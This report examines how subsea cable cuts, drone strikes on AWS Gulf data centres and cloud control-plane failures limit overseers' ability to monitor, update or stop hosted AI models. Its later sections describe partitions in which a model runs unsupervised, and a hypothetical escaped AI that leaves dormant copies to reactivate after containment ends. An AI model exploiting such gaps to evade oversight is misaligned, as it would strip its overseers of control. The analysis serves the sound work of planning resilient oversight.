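Sahoo and Acharya tried a second method, based on timing. If two networks depend on the same damaged cable route, they might both withdraw an unusual number of network routes in the same minute. The researchers chose networks known to depend on particular cables and checked the hour around each of several incidents in 2024. None of the 12 pairs they expected to fail together did so within the same minute, but coincidences appeared 44% of the time when they shuffled the data at random. They rejected the method because it could not distinguish a shared failure from ordinary noise.

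The data showed that routes kept changing in separate bursts after the damage. Networks that depended on SEACOM and EASSy were disrupted in different minutes, although the two cables had failed together. An overseer watching two connections might therefore see them fail minutes apart and mistake the failures for unrelated faults.

Their third test compared the lists of sites where 47 large network operators connect to other networks. For each pair, they divided the number of sites the two operators share by the number used by at least one of them. The average was 9.4% for operators based in the same region and 2.4% for operators in different regions. Both operators in 153 of the 1,081 possible pairs use one campus in Marseille, so a fire or power failure there could affect many customers' main and backup connections at once. The operators supply these lists themselves, and some report their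 sites more carefully than others.

The highest overlap, 42%, was between SEACOM and Liquid Intelligent Technologies, an African network operator that belongs to the group that owns EASSy. A customer could easily choose one as a backup for the other. Whether that customer lost both connections on 12 May 2024 would have depended on which cables carried Liquid's traffic, and customers normally cannot see that.

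### How much of the damage is deliberate?

Most cable faults are accidents, but deliberate damage matters more for oversight than its frequency suggests, because an attacker can choose which cables to cut and when. The ICPC says on its website that it knows of no verified case of state-sponsored sabotage since the Second World War, though it describes this belief as anecdotal. By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states as fact in its *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) that China has sabotaged cables near Taiwan and in the Baltic.

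The ICPC's wording allows for considerable deliberate damage by people not acting for a state. Madory recalls that in March 2013 the Egyptian navy arrested divers who had damaged the SeaMeWe-4 cable with explosives off Alexandria, apparently while trying to collect scrap metal. That year someone also blew up a cable's landing station in eastern Libya. In Gabon, saboteurs cut the link from the country's subsea cable twice in 2015, apparently because of a labour dispute. Madory considers sabotage fairly common on land and confirmed sabotage at sea very rare.

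Intent is harder to prove at sea because a deliberate anchor strike looks the same as an accidental one. Mok (2026), in *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, calls such attacks a hit-and-run method that carries little liability and is easy to deny.

### Who can investigate a ship

The law also makes it hard to investigate and punish cable damage. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from shore, and can make and enforce laws there. In its exclusive economic zone, farther out, it can maintain and repair cables but has much less power to punish someone who damages them. Jurisdiction normally belongs to the country where the ship is registered or to the suspect's own country. A government whose cable has been cut may therefore have to ask another government to investigate, and that government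 may itself be under suspicion.

Recent cases have had very different outcomes.

| Ship | Cable damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Yi Peng 3* | C-Lion1 in the Baltic, November 2024 | China led the inquiry, and investigators did not establish intent |
| *Eagle S* | Cables in the Gulf of Finland, December 2024 | A Finnish court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later revived it |
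| *Hong Tai 58* | TPKM3, between Taiwan and Penghu, February 2025 | A Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison |
| *Hai Hong Gong 66* | Cable off Taiwan | Taiwanese prosecutors brought no charges against the captain |
| *Fitburg* | Two cables between Finland and Estonia, December 2025 | A Finnish court jailed the captain and a crew member |

The cases of *Yi Peng 3* and *Hong Tai 58* differ mainly in where the damage happened. According to Mok, *Yi Peng 3* dragged its anchor for a day and a half over more than 180 nautical miles. The ship was Chinese and the cable broke in international waters, so European investigators could board but not lead the inquiry, and Chinese officials were present when they questioned the crew. *Hong Tai 58*, a Chinese vessel registered in Togo, cut its cable inside Taiwan's territorial sea, so Taiwan could arrest the captain and run the whole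 case without China.

The *Fitburg* case may extend what a coastal state can do. Finland seized the ship on 31 December 2025 while it was sailing from St Petersburg to Israel. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and a crew member from Azerbaijan to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages. The court found that they had acted intentionally when the ship dragged an anchor chain for about 130 kilometres. Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction, and the captain plans to appeal. If the higher courts uphold the verdict, other coastal states will probably be more willing to seize ships.

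### Accident or sabotage?

For now, the Helsinki verdict establishes intent, but not that a government gave an order. Officials linked the 2023 cuts to cables serving Taiwan's Matsu islands to Chinese vessels, but according to Tong, the public evidence did not establish that Beijing had ordered deliberate interference. The argument that states are behind these incidents therefore has to rely on the pattern.

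Cable damage has clustered in the Baltic and around Taiwan. The maritime analytics company Windward, quoted in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), counts at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Taiwan had four disruptions in the first two months of 2025. Mok adds that most of the ships found to have caused damage in the two areas were owned or registered in Russia or China.

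Eleven cables in 27 months is about five a year. At the world average of one fault a year for every 8,000 to 9,400 kilometres of cable, that would be normal for roughly 40,000 to 45,000 kilometres, probably far more than the Baltic has. But the world average includes the deep ocean, where faults are rare. The Baltic is only 55 metres deep on average and the Taiwan Strait about 150, and both are full of ships. Windward's figure may also include power cables, which the world average excludes. Comparing the same seas before and after 2023 would be more useful than comparing them with the rest of the world.

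The ownership of the ships is also weak evidence of sabotage unless one knows how much of the local traffic is Russian or Chinese. Ships going to and from Russian ports cross the Baltic all the time, and many Chinese ships sail near Taiwan. Even if every cut were an accident, many of the ships responsible would have links to one of the two countries.

The long drags are harder to explain as accidents. By Mok's figures, *Yi Peng 3* averaged about five knots during its day-and-a-half drag. That is slow for a cargo ship, and a crew should notice an anchor holding it back. Still, negligence on that scale does occur. After a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in January 2025, a Swedish prosecutor blamed weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship, although the prime minister said such things do not happen by chance so often.

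Russia's exercise near Svalbard in spring 2026 damaged no cables but is evidence of preparation to disable them. Two unnamed Western officials told Reuters, in a report carried by MarineLink, that a Russian directorate for deep-sea operations had used submersibles to simulate the use of a new weapon that disables cables without leaving traces. They said the exercise rehearsed a conflict with NATO. The two Svalbard cables lie as deep as 2,700 metres, far below the reach of a normal ship's anchor. Britain and Norway had confirmed in April that they had uncovered covert Russian activity, but the account of the weapon depends on the unnamed officials.

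Windward also reports on ships moving slowly over seabed infrastructure, which security experts regard as mapping for later attacks. In 2025 the number of these ships rose 52% in the North Sea, to 13,079, and fell 5% in the Baltic, to 526. These counts are modest support for the theory of sabotage, because ships also move slowly for innocent reasons, such as bad weather or waiting for a berth, and Windward sells risk analysis.

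Some of the Baltic and Taiwanese damage was probably deliberate, and courts have found deliberate damage in two cases. State direction is plausible but unproven, and the lack of proof is not very reassuring when the method is designed to look like an accident. A successful covert campaign would not meet the ICPC's standard of verification. The commission's unqualified claim, however, goes further than the court record.

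For an overseer, the two readings differ mainly in how many cables might fail together. Accidents usually damage one cable, and the worst natural events on record damaged a group of cables that run close together. Most suspected sabotage has affected one or two cables at a time, in seas with other routes. A state preparing for war would have reason to cut many more at once. An overseer of an AI system in Taiwan should therefore plan for the loss of several routes in a crisis, even if every past cut there was an accident.

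Governments have responded to the risk of both accidental and deliberate cuts. NATO and a British-led group of countries began new patrols and monitoring in the Baltic in January 2025, but these did not prevent the *Fitburg* incident at the end of that year. Taiwan's government approved draft amendments to seven laws in 2025, according to 9DASHLINE's *Taiwan’s undersea cables are an Indo-Pacific crisis test*. ISDP's *Beyond Cable Protection* lists higher penalties, more surveillance and backup communication systems among Taiwan's measures. The backup systems are the most useful of these to an overseer because they work whether or not a cut was deliberate. 9DASHLINE argues that backup systems and quick repairs also weaken the motive for an attack, since cutting a cable puts less pressure on a place that can quickly restore its connections.

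## How concentrated are AI data centres, and what happens when one is hit?

Overseers depend less on cables if their country has its own AI capacity, but most countries have very little. The United States hosts most of the world's capacity, and five American companies own most of it.

### Where the capacity is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia processor. On those figures, all countries except the United States and China share about three million.

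The Chinese figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the American share of 72% is a coincidence, since the five companies also have processors in other countries and other companies own capacity in the United States.

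Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Losing Colossus 2 would therefore remove as much capacity as losing about 14 data centres the size of Horinger.

Most countries have no AI processors in a large public cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions and found AI processors in 132 of them, spread across 33 countries. Only 24 countries had the equipment to train models. The UN has 193 members, so in about 160 countries anyone who wants to run a large model through a major cloud has to use servers abroad. That figure slightly overstates the dependence, because some of those countries have university supercomputers or private data centres that the researchers did not count.

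A 2023 OECD pilot study found that only 17 of the organisation's 38 member countries, most of them rich, hosted AI computing in public clouds, and four of those could run large models but not train them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building them locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them. During a cable cut, a local regulator could still visit a foreign-run site but might be unable to reach the people with authority over it.

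This concentration helps American developers, who have most of their capacity at home and would rarely need a subsea cable to reach it. The exception is a model that runs abroad, close to its users. Companies were building data centres in the Gulf, among other places.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the Middle East had one cloud data centre in 2018 and had gained 18 cloud regions by March 2026. AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022.

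At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes, objects hit one of AWS's data centres in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to the building and its generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. A second availability zone in the UAE failed. Early the next morning, a zone in Bahrain lost power.

AWS first described the Bahrain failure as a localised power issue. It did not mention drones until 36 hours after the first hit, so an overseer relying on its notices would not have known until then that the data centres were under attack. AWS then announced that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by hitting something nearby. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility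 and gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason.

| Date in 2026 | Region | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Drones hit two data centres, and two of the three zones fail |
| 2 March | Bahrain | One zone loses power after a strike nearby |
| 3 March | Both | AWS moves its updates from the public page to messages for affected customers |
| 23–24 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
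| April | Bahrain | A second zone fails, and the region becomes unavailable |
| 30 April | Both | AWS expects restoration to take several months |
| 15 September | UAE | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two |
| 15 September | Bahrain | AWS gives up on data held only in the region and promises an update in early 2027 |

The dates come partly from Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which recorded when AWS posted its early notices. It lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, but AWS's later notices contradict that. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which reproduces those notices, still showed a major outage in both regions in mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike. AWS's other recent incidents in Sentivel's records took an average of 1.8 hours to resolve.

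AWS's early estimates were far too optimistic. On the morning of 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take many hours, and that afternoon it expected at least a day. At the end of April, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported Amazon's new estimate of months. A customer who had waited for the region to return and had no copy of their data elsewhere would have lost that data.

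### Which services failed, and what customers did

AWS reported errors in its virtual machines, storage, databases and several other services. The important ones for oversight were CloudWatch, which collects logs and performance data, and the management console and command-line tool, which customers use to change or stop their systems. The console was working again by 3 March, but *AWS Outage* (2026), a log kept by Red Hat, a software company with customers in the UAE region, records that most of the underlying services were still offline then. An overseer could probably have logged in and sent a command to change or stop a system, but without being sure that it would take effect.

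AWS's notices did not mention Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but they did not list every affected service. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, and there is no evidence that it ran this model in the Gulf. The strikes show what happens to a cloud region under attack, but not how any particular AI system behaved.

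AWS first advised customers in Bahrain to move to one of the region's undamaged zones or to another region. Within a day it was urging everyone with systems in the Middle East to consider moving them to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific. Leaving turned out to be the better option, because a second Bahrain zone failed in April. AWS says most customers had left the region by then.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf are often legally required to keep their data inside the country. Christian describes how these customers had to put up with the outage while their local data centres were offline. Several large banks in the UAE reported serious disruption, and the ride and food delivery service Careem went down. Data residency rules give a government more legal control over data, and sometimes over the AI systems that use it, but in this case they also kept the data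 within range of the drones.

### Why three zones were not enough

AWS builds each region from several availability zones so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. This works well when failures are independent. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing on any given day, two or more would fail together on about one day in 3,400. But if one attacker is choosing the targets, the chance that a second zone fails after the first is much higher than 1%.

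InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS admitted the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand. In the UAE, the third zone kept working normally at first, although some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two. By September, AWS listed that zone as affected too.

The second Bahrain disruption was also hard to follow from outside. According to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), AWS blamed drones in the area but did not say whether they had hit its buildings. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found that the public status page still showed the 3 March update three weeks later. AWS had told customers that it would contact them directly, so they may have known more, but a regulator who was not a customer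 would have had to rely on the press.

### The cables through the Strait of Hormuz

The war also endangered the cables that connect the Gulf to the rest of the world. Mauldin (2026) explains in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, a TeleGeography analysis from two weeks into the war, that the cables through the Strait of Hormuz all run through Omani waters because of long-standing difficulties with Iran. The cables are therefore close together, so one accident could break several.

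An attack can break subsea cables without targeting them. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, caused the 2024 Red Sea failures by damaging a ship, which dragged its anchor for two weeks before it sank. Mauldin thinks an attack on a ship near Hormuz could have the same result. He reported no broken cables in the strait, although by then drones had damaged three data centres.

A cut in the strait would affect some Gulf states more than others. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has one to Iraq as well. The UAE also has land links to its neighbours, and most of its subsea cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, so their traffic does not have to pass through the strait. Saudi Arabia gets most of its international capacity from cables on the Red Sea coast.

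None of these countries would lose all international contact if every cable in the strait broke. But Mauldin warns that the land routes might not have room for all the diverted traffic and could also be damaged in the fighting. Someone in London overseeing a model hosted in Bahrain would most likely still have a link through Saudi Arabia, but a degraded one.

The link could stay degraded for a long time. E-Marine, the UAE company that repairs cables in the Gulf, had five ships in March, but only one was inside the Gulf. The others could not have helped if the strait was closed, and the one inside would still have needed permits and safe waters. In the Red Sea, where repair crews had similar problems, the three cables that broke in 2024 took six months to repair. Three of the four that broke in September 2025 took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

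Mauldin also expected the fighting to delay new cables, including the Pearls branch of 2Africa, which would extend that system into the Gulf. Work on 2Africa and several other systems in the Red Sea was already on hold. The owners of SeaMeWe-6, another delayed cable, had planned to avoid the conflict in the Red Sea by routing the cable through the Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia, but there was now conflict in the Gulf too.

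### An outage without physical damage

In October 2025 a software fault disabled many of AWS's control functions in Northern Virginia without any damage to its buildings. AWS describes the fault in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. They find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS program, the planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another, the enactor, put the latest list into DNS. On the night of 19 October one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it installed that list, another enactor installed a more recent one. The slow enactor then replaced the recent list with its outdated one. The other enactor was deleting old lists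 at that moment and deleted this one too, which left DynamoDB with no address in DNS. The automation could not repair the mistake, so engineers fixed it by hand.

They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the effects spread and lasted over 14 hours in total.

| What customers had trouble with | Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Signing in to the management console | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
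| Getting temporary security credentials | 11:51 pm to 1:19 am, and 8:31 to 9:59 am |
| Opening or reading support cases | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Starting new virtual machines | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |

Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so an AI model on them could have kept answering users, provided that the rest of its software did not need DynamoDB or another failing service. Its overseer, however, might have been unable to sign in. Some customers also got errors when they tried to sign in to the console in regions outside Virginia. An overseer who was already signed in had a better chance of reaching the model than one who still had to sign in.

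Stopping a machine may also have been difficult. Each physical server has a lease with an AWS management system and renews it every few minutes. During the outage these leases began to expire. The virtual machines on the affected servers kept running, but AWS could not change their state until it had set up a new lease. Switching a machine off is a change of state, so stop commands may have had to wait, in some cases until AWS had restored all the leases at 5:28 am. AWS does not say how many stop commands failed, but it mentions machines that shut down during the event, so some probably worked.

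The usual fallback is to ask the provider for help, but for almost three hours customers could not open a support case. The support system moved to another region, as AWS had designed it to do in an emergency, but a separate system that holds account information began returning incorrect responses, which locked out legitimate customers. An overseer who could phone someone at AWS would have been better off than one who relied on the website.

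### Losing the AI or losing contact with it

A strike that destroys a model's servers stops that copy of the model without anyone logging in or sending a command. The fire department in the UAE needed no connection to AWS's control plane to turn off the power, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. When a cable breaks or a login service fails, the servers still have electricity, and the model may keep working while its overseers cannot see or stop it. For someone worried about a dangerous AI system, this loss of control is worse than a strike, even though a strike does far more damage.

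The stop may not last. The developer has other copies of the weights, and a customer with a backup can restart the system in another region, as AWS advised its Gulf customers to do. A model that served a bank in Abu Dhabi could be running a few days later in Frankfurt, where the UAE's regulator would have less power over it. If the customer restored an old backup, the new system might also lack recent corrections or still accept withdrawn logins.

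A strike can also destroy the evidence of what a model did. AWS could not recover data, including any logs, that customers kept only in Bahrain. Bedrock's records of traffic to some Anthropic models also stay in the region that handled the request. If a model had done something harmful the week before an attack, investigators might have nothing to examine.

Most damage is partial, which makes the contrast less clear. In the first days after the strikes, two of the UAE region's three zones were seriously disrupted and the third was mostly working, while CloudWatch and the console had errors across the region. A model in the damaged zones would probably have stopped. A model in the third could have kept running with its monitoring and controls impaired, much like a system in Virginia five months earlier.

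A strike on a data centre can also leave systems elsewhere without supervision, if the building housed their control plane, the software used to manage them. Kong sells gateways, programs that check and forward requests to a company's other software. Customers run the gateways themselves but change the rules through a control plane that Kong hosts. Its Middle East control plane was on AWS's servers in the Gulf. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that customers' traffic kept flowing through the gateways during the outage. On 2 March, however, customers could not change the rules for at least four hours, and possibly for most of the day.

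If one of those gateways had controlled access to an AI model, users could have kept sending the model requests while the customer was unable to block them at the gateway. Monitoring took longer to recover. Kong accepted the gateways' activity data after a partial recovery that evening, but customers could not see new data until several hours later. Changes to users' permissions were also delayed. Kong limited the delay to 15 minutes, during which someone who had just lost access might still have been able to get in.

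Kong moved its control plane to a backup region, also in the Middle East, and by 3 March almost everything was working again. On 2 April it announced an indefinite outage and advised customers to switch to a control plane in Europe, Australia, India or the United States. Switching would protect their controls from another strike in the Gulf, but customers whose gateways remained there would need a working cable to change the gateways' rules.

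## What can overseers still see, change or stop when the link fails?

Companies that offer hosted AI models already have several ways to limit or stop their use, all of which work over the network. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS each offer some of them. A provider can throttle a customer by accepting fewer of its requests, suspend the customer's access, or, usually after giving notice, withdraw one version of a model. As a last resort it could end the whole service, though none of Ansari's examples covers that step.

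Account suspensions are routine. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company's current *Usage Policy* lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination as possible responses to a suspected violation.

Withdrawing a leading model without notice is much rarer, but it has happened. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it began doing so that day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban ended about three weeks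 later. Newsday (2026) reports that Fable 5 then returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went only to government-approved American organisations.

A developer with a working network can therefore withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people very quickly. But the order does not show what Anthropic could have done without that network. The order also removed only access to the model. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could bring Fable 5 back.

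Throttling, suspension and withdrawal all work by changing a record, such as a customer's limit, an account's status or the list of available models. The servers that admit requests act on this record, and if a change cannot reach them, they keep using the old version. AWS describes a similar problem in *Appendix A*, its guidance on services with a single control plane. When the control plane for company-wide policies fails, existing policies stay in force but customers may be unable to change them. A company that planned to stop a model by forbidding all its accounts to use it would have to add that rule before the failure.

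### How much capacity each function needs

A stop command takes a few hundred bytes, or a few kilobytes with the messages that set up a secure session. For the logs, if each request and its answer together contain 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 4 bytes per token, they take 8 kilobytes. A service with a million requests a day would produce 8 gigabytes of logs a day, and sending them would take an average of 0.74 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A service with a billion requests a day would need 740 Mbit/s.

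The next table shows how long each transfer would take on three connections. The slowest is about what a modest satellite link might provide.

| What the overseer sends or receives | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command (500 bytes) | 0.004 seconds | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| One day's logs, a million requests (8 GB) | 18 hours | 11 minutes | 6 seconds |
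| One day's logs, a billion requests (8 TB) | 2 years | 7.4 days | 1.8 hours |
| New weights (1 TB) | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

If a day's logs take longer than a day to send, the overseer falls further behind every day. At 100 Mbit/s, the overseer of the larger service would receive about one seventh of the text.

These figures are averages for plain text. Traffic at the busiest hour might be twice the average, and images or audio would add far more. Compression would reduce the traffic, often shrinking text to a third of its size or less. Some customers also send much more than others. Ansari gives Anthropic's highest published limit as up to 10 million input tokens a minute. At 4 bytes per token, one customer at that limit would send 5.3 Mbit/s, as much as seven million of the average requests above.

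If software inside the data centre screens the traffic and forwards one request in a thousand, the larger service needs only 0.74 Mbit/s, but the overseer sees only what the software was built to catch. Improving that software remotely is harder on a poor connection, since a new 4-gigabyte filter model would take about nine hours to send at 1 Mbit/s.

As a link degrades, sending full logs from a large service becomes impractical first, then sending new weights, then sending full logs from a small service. Alerts, settings changes and stop commands need so little capacity that they still get through under almost any degradation. Developers can usually wait weeks to replace a model's weights, so the first serious loss for most overseers is full monitoring, even at a small service.

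That order applies only when capacity is short. If a login service or control plane fails, as in AWS's outage of October 2025, an overseer may still receive some data but be unable to send a working stop command. In a partition, the overseer loses the ability to see, change and stop the system all at once.

### What machines do after they lose contact

The best-documented example of machines cut off from their control plane is AWS Outposts, racks of AWS equipment in a customer's own building. AWS manages them from one of its regions over a connection called the service link. When the link fails, the virtual machines on the rack keep running and people on the local network can still use them. AWS warns in *Outposts rack maintenance* that commands to start, stop or terminate machines might not work, but says in *Thinking in terms of failure modes* that such commands will fail.

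An Outpost is a hard case because its control plane is elsewhere. A full AWS region has most of its control planes on site, so if a cable cut isolated the region, someone inside it with a valid login could probably still stop a machine in the normal way, but an overseer abroad could not.

Companies also manage many of their programs with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a group of machines. Its control plane decides what should run where, and an agent on each machine carries out its decisions. In AWS's tests, described in *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, programs kept running on machines that lost contact with the control plane, because only the agent on a machine can remove its programs and it had received no instruction to do so.

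The administrator's screen can be misleading during such a partition. If the whole group of machines loses contact, Kubernetes lists them as "Not Ready" but leaves the status of their programs unchanged. If only a minority of the machines in a zone lose contact, the control plane waits 5 minutes and 40 seconds, starts replacement programs on other machines, and marks the originals as "Terminating". The originals are still running, so an overseer could wrongly believe they were being stopped.

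If the program were an AI agent paying invoices, two copies might now be paying the same ones. Kubernetes does not automatically start a replacement for programs that must never run twice. Administrators can force it to delete the old program from its records, but Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that this happens immediately, whether or not the program has stopped. A replacement can then start under the same name while the original is still running.

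An ordinary deletion order is safer because it stays pending until contact returns, when the agent on the machine receives it and carries it out. If an overseer issues one during a partition, it will not stop the program until reconnection, which may be weeks later.

Someone on site could also cut the power, but whether programs start again when it returns depends on the software. A Kubernetes machine that restarts during a partition does not normally restart its programs, since it must first get instructions from the control plane. A virtual machine that AWS has already launched can start again after a reboot without the control plane, as AWS explains in *Static stability*. In *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024), AWS extended automatic recovery after power failures to more machines on Outposts, even when the service link is down. Yet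 AWS warns that an Outpost may fail to come back by itself after a complete power outage. Because some machines can restart on their own, anyone who wants a lasting stop has to keep the power off.

### Who is on which side of the break?

A partition does not always make a harmful AI system more dangerous, because the harm can continue without oversight only if the model keeps running, its output still reaches whatever it can harm, and every overseer who could intervene is out of reach. A break can divide a model, its target and an overseer in only four ways, which the next table compares with an unbroken link.

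| Who is cut off | Can the model do new harm to the target? | What can the overseer do? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, though links may be slow | Yes | Stop the model and repair the damage |
| The model, from the target and the overseer | No | Repair the damage, but not stop the model |
| The target, from the model and the overseer | No | Stop the model, but not inspect the target |
| The overseer, from the model and the target | Yes | Nothing |
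| All three, from one another | No | Nothing |

The fourth row is the only one in which harm continues and the overseer can do nothing. Suppose a model hosted in Bahrain decides loan applications for a Bahraini bank and has begun to reject every applicant from one district. If its overseer in London loses contact with Bahrain, the rejections continue. If the model were also in London, the same break would cut it off from the bank and the rejections would stop, but the bank would have no AI system for its loans.

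The table covers one target at a time, but a model cut off from a bank in London may still be connected to a bank near where it is hosted, so the overseer has to consider each one. The argument also has exceptions.

Harm can continue after the cable breaks if the model has left part of the AI system on the target's side, such as a running script, a job scheduled for next week or a smaller model installed on the target's own computers.

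Many coding agents work partly in this way. A program on the customer's computer sends each step to a model in a data centre and carries out the commands that come back. When the connection fails, the program receives no new commands, but one that is already deleting files will finish.

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets requirements for customers who let Claude control equipment that could injure people, such as vehicles, presses or medical pumps, without a human approving each action. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. A cable failure that cuts off only the overseer would not make the equipment stop or hold a safe state, because it would still be connected to Claude.

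A second exception is that a hosted AI system usually has several overseers, so the fourth row is a complete loss of oversight only if the break cuts all of them off from the system. Staff at the data centre, the local customer or the power company may be able to stop a model that its developer cannot reach. But these people may not know that anything is wrong. If the cable broke just after the developer's safety team in London found the fault in the loan model, the staff in Bahrain would see a service that seemed to be working normally.

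A cable break can also help contain an AI system that has escaped human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists network segmentation and shutdown among the containment measures, and an accidental break has some of the same effect as segmentation because it confines the system to the networks on its side. This protects well if the system is confined to a single building, but poorly if it can still reach a whole country's banks, hospitals and power stations.

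Gruetzemacher also warns that a hostile system might survive containment by leaving dormant copies on other devices and become active again when the containment ends. Reconnecting a cable would end an accidental containment even if no one had dealt with the AI system. Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual and not based on a real incident of this kind, but it gives overseers a practical reason to have their stop commands ready before the link returns.

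### The four layouts in a degraded link and a partition

The next table applies this reasoning to the four layouts from the beginning of the report, assuming the overseer has no backup connection.

| Layout and overseer | Connection | Monitor | Update | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Home-run model: developer | Degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (a) Home-run model: developer | Partition from users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
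| (a) Home-run model: customer abroad | Degraded | Slowly | Yes, for instructions | Yes |
| (a) Home-run model: customer abroad | Partition | No | No | No |
| (b) Model in a foreign data centre: developer | Degraded | Alerts yes, full logs late for a large service | Settings yes, new weights slowly | Yes, perhaps after several attempts |
| (b) Model in a foreign data centre: developer | Partition | No | No | No, only people on the model's side can |
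| (c) Model acting in a third country: overseer in contact with the model | Partition from the target | The model yes, the target no | Yes | The model yes, leftover scripts no |
| (c) Model acting in a third country: overseer cut off from both | Partition | No | No | No |
| (d) Downloaded weights: developer | Any | No, even before the break | No | No |
| (d) Downloaded weights: operator with local servers | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes |

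In layout (a), only people abroad lose control, which matters most when a customer's agent is working on the model's side of the break. A company in Fiji might use an agent in Virginia to manage an online shop that also runs in Virginia. If Fiji lost all its connections, the agent could keep changing prices and issuing refunds until it finished its task. The developer could stop the agent but would have no particular reason to, because it would look like any other customer's agent.

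Layout (b) is the clearest example of the fourth row. How long such a model would keep working depends on what else it needs. If each new session required a login check abroad, as might happen with OpenAI's regional option, a partition would gradually shut out users, and the model would become idle even though no one had stopped it. If the builders had kept a copy of the login data in the region, as AWS does, the model could keep answering.

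The developer in layout (b) also relies on the data centre's owner to cooperate. Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI models in use, including an off switch, against different opponents. Against a state that operates the servers itself, Ansari judged 17 inadequate, including the off switch, and the other three only partly effective. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that in some countries the developer would not have much control even with an intact cable.

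In layout (c), what the overseer can do depends on which connection breaks. If the target is cut off, the overseer can halt the model but may not know whether its last action succeeded. For example, an agent might send a payment instruction just before the link fails and never receive the bank's confirmation. If the agent resends the instruction after reconnection, the bank may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the bank may never pay.

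In layout (d), what the operator can still see, change or stop depends on where the servers are. An operator who runs downloaded weights on rented machines in another country has the same problem as the developer in layout (b), and may not have a provider's safety team at the other end of the link.

### When a stop command gets no reply

If an overseer in London sends a stop command to a model in Bahrain and receives no answer, the command may have been lost on the way, in which case the model is still running. The model may also have stopped and its confirmation been lost, or the data centre may have lost power before the command arrived. The overseer can't tell which happened from the lack of a reply. AWS's alerts have a similar limitation, since an Outpost customer is notified that the service link is down whether the cause is a network fault or a power problem at the site.

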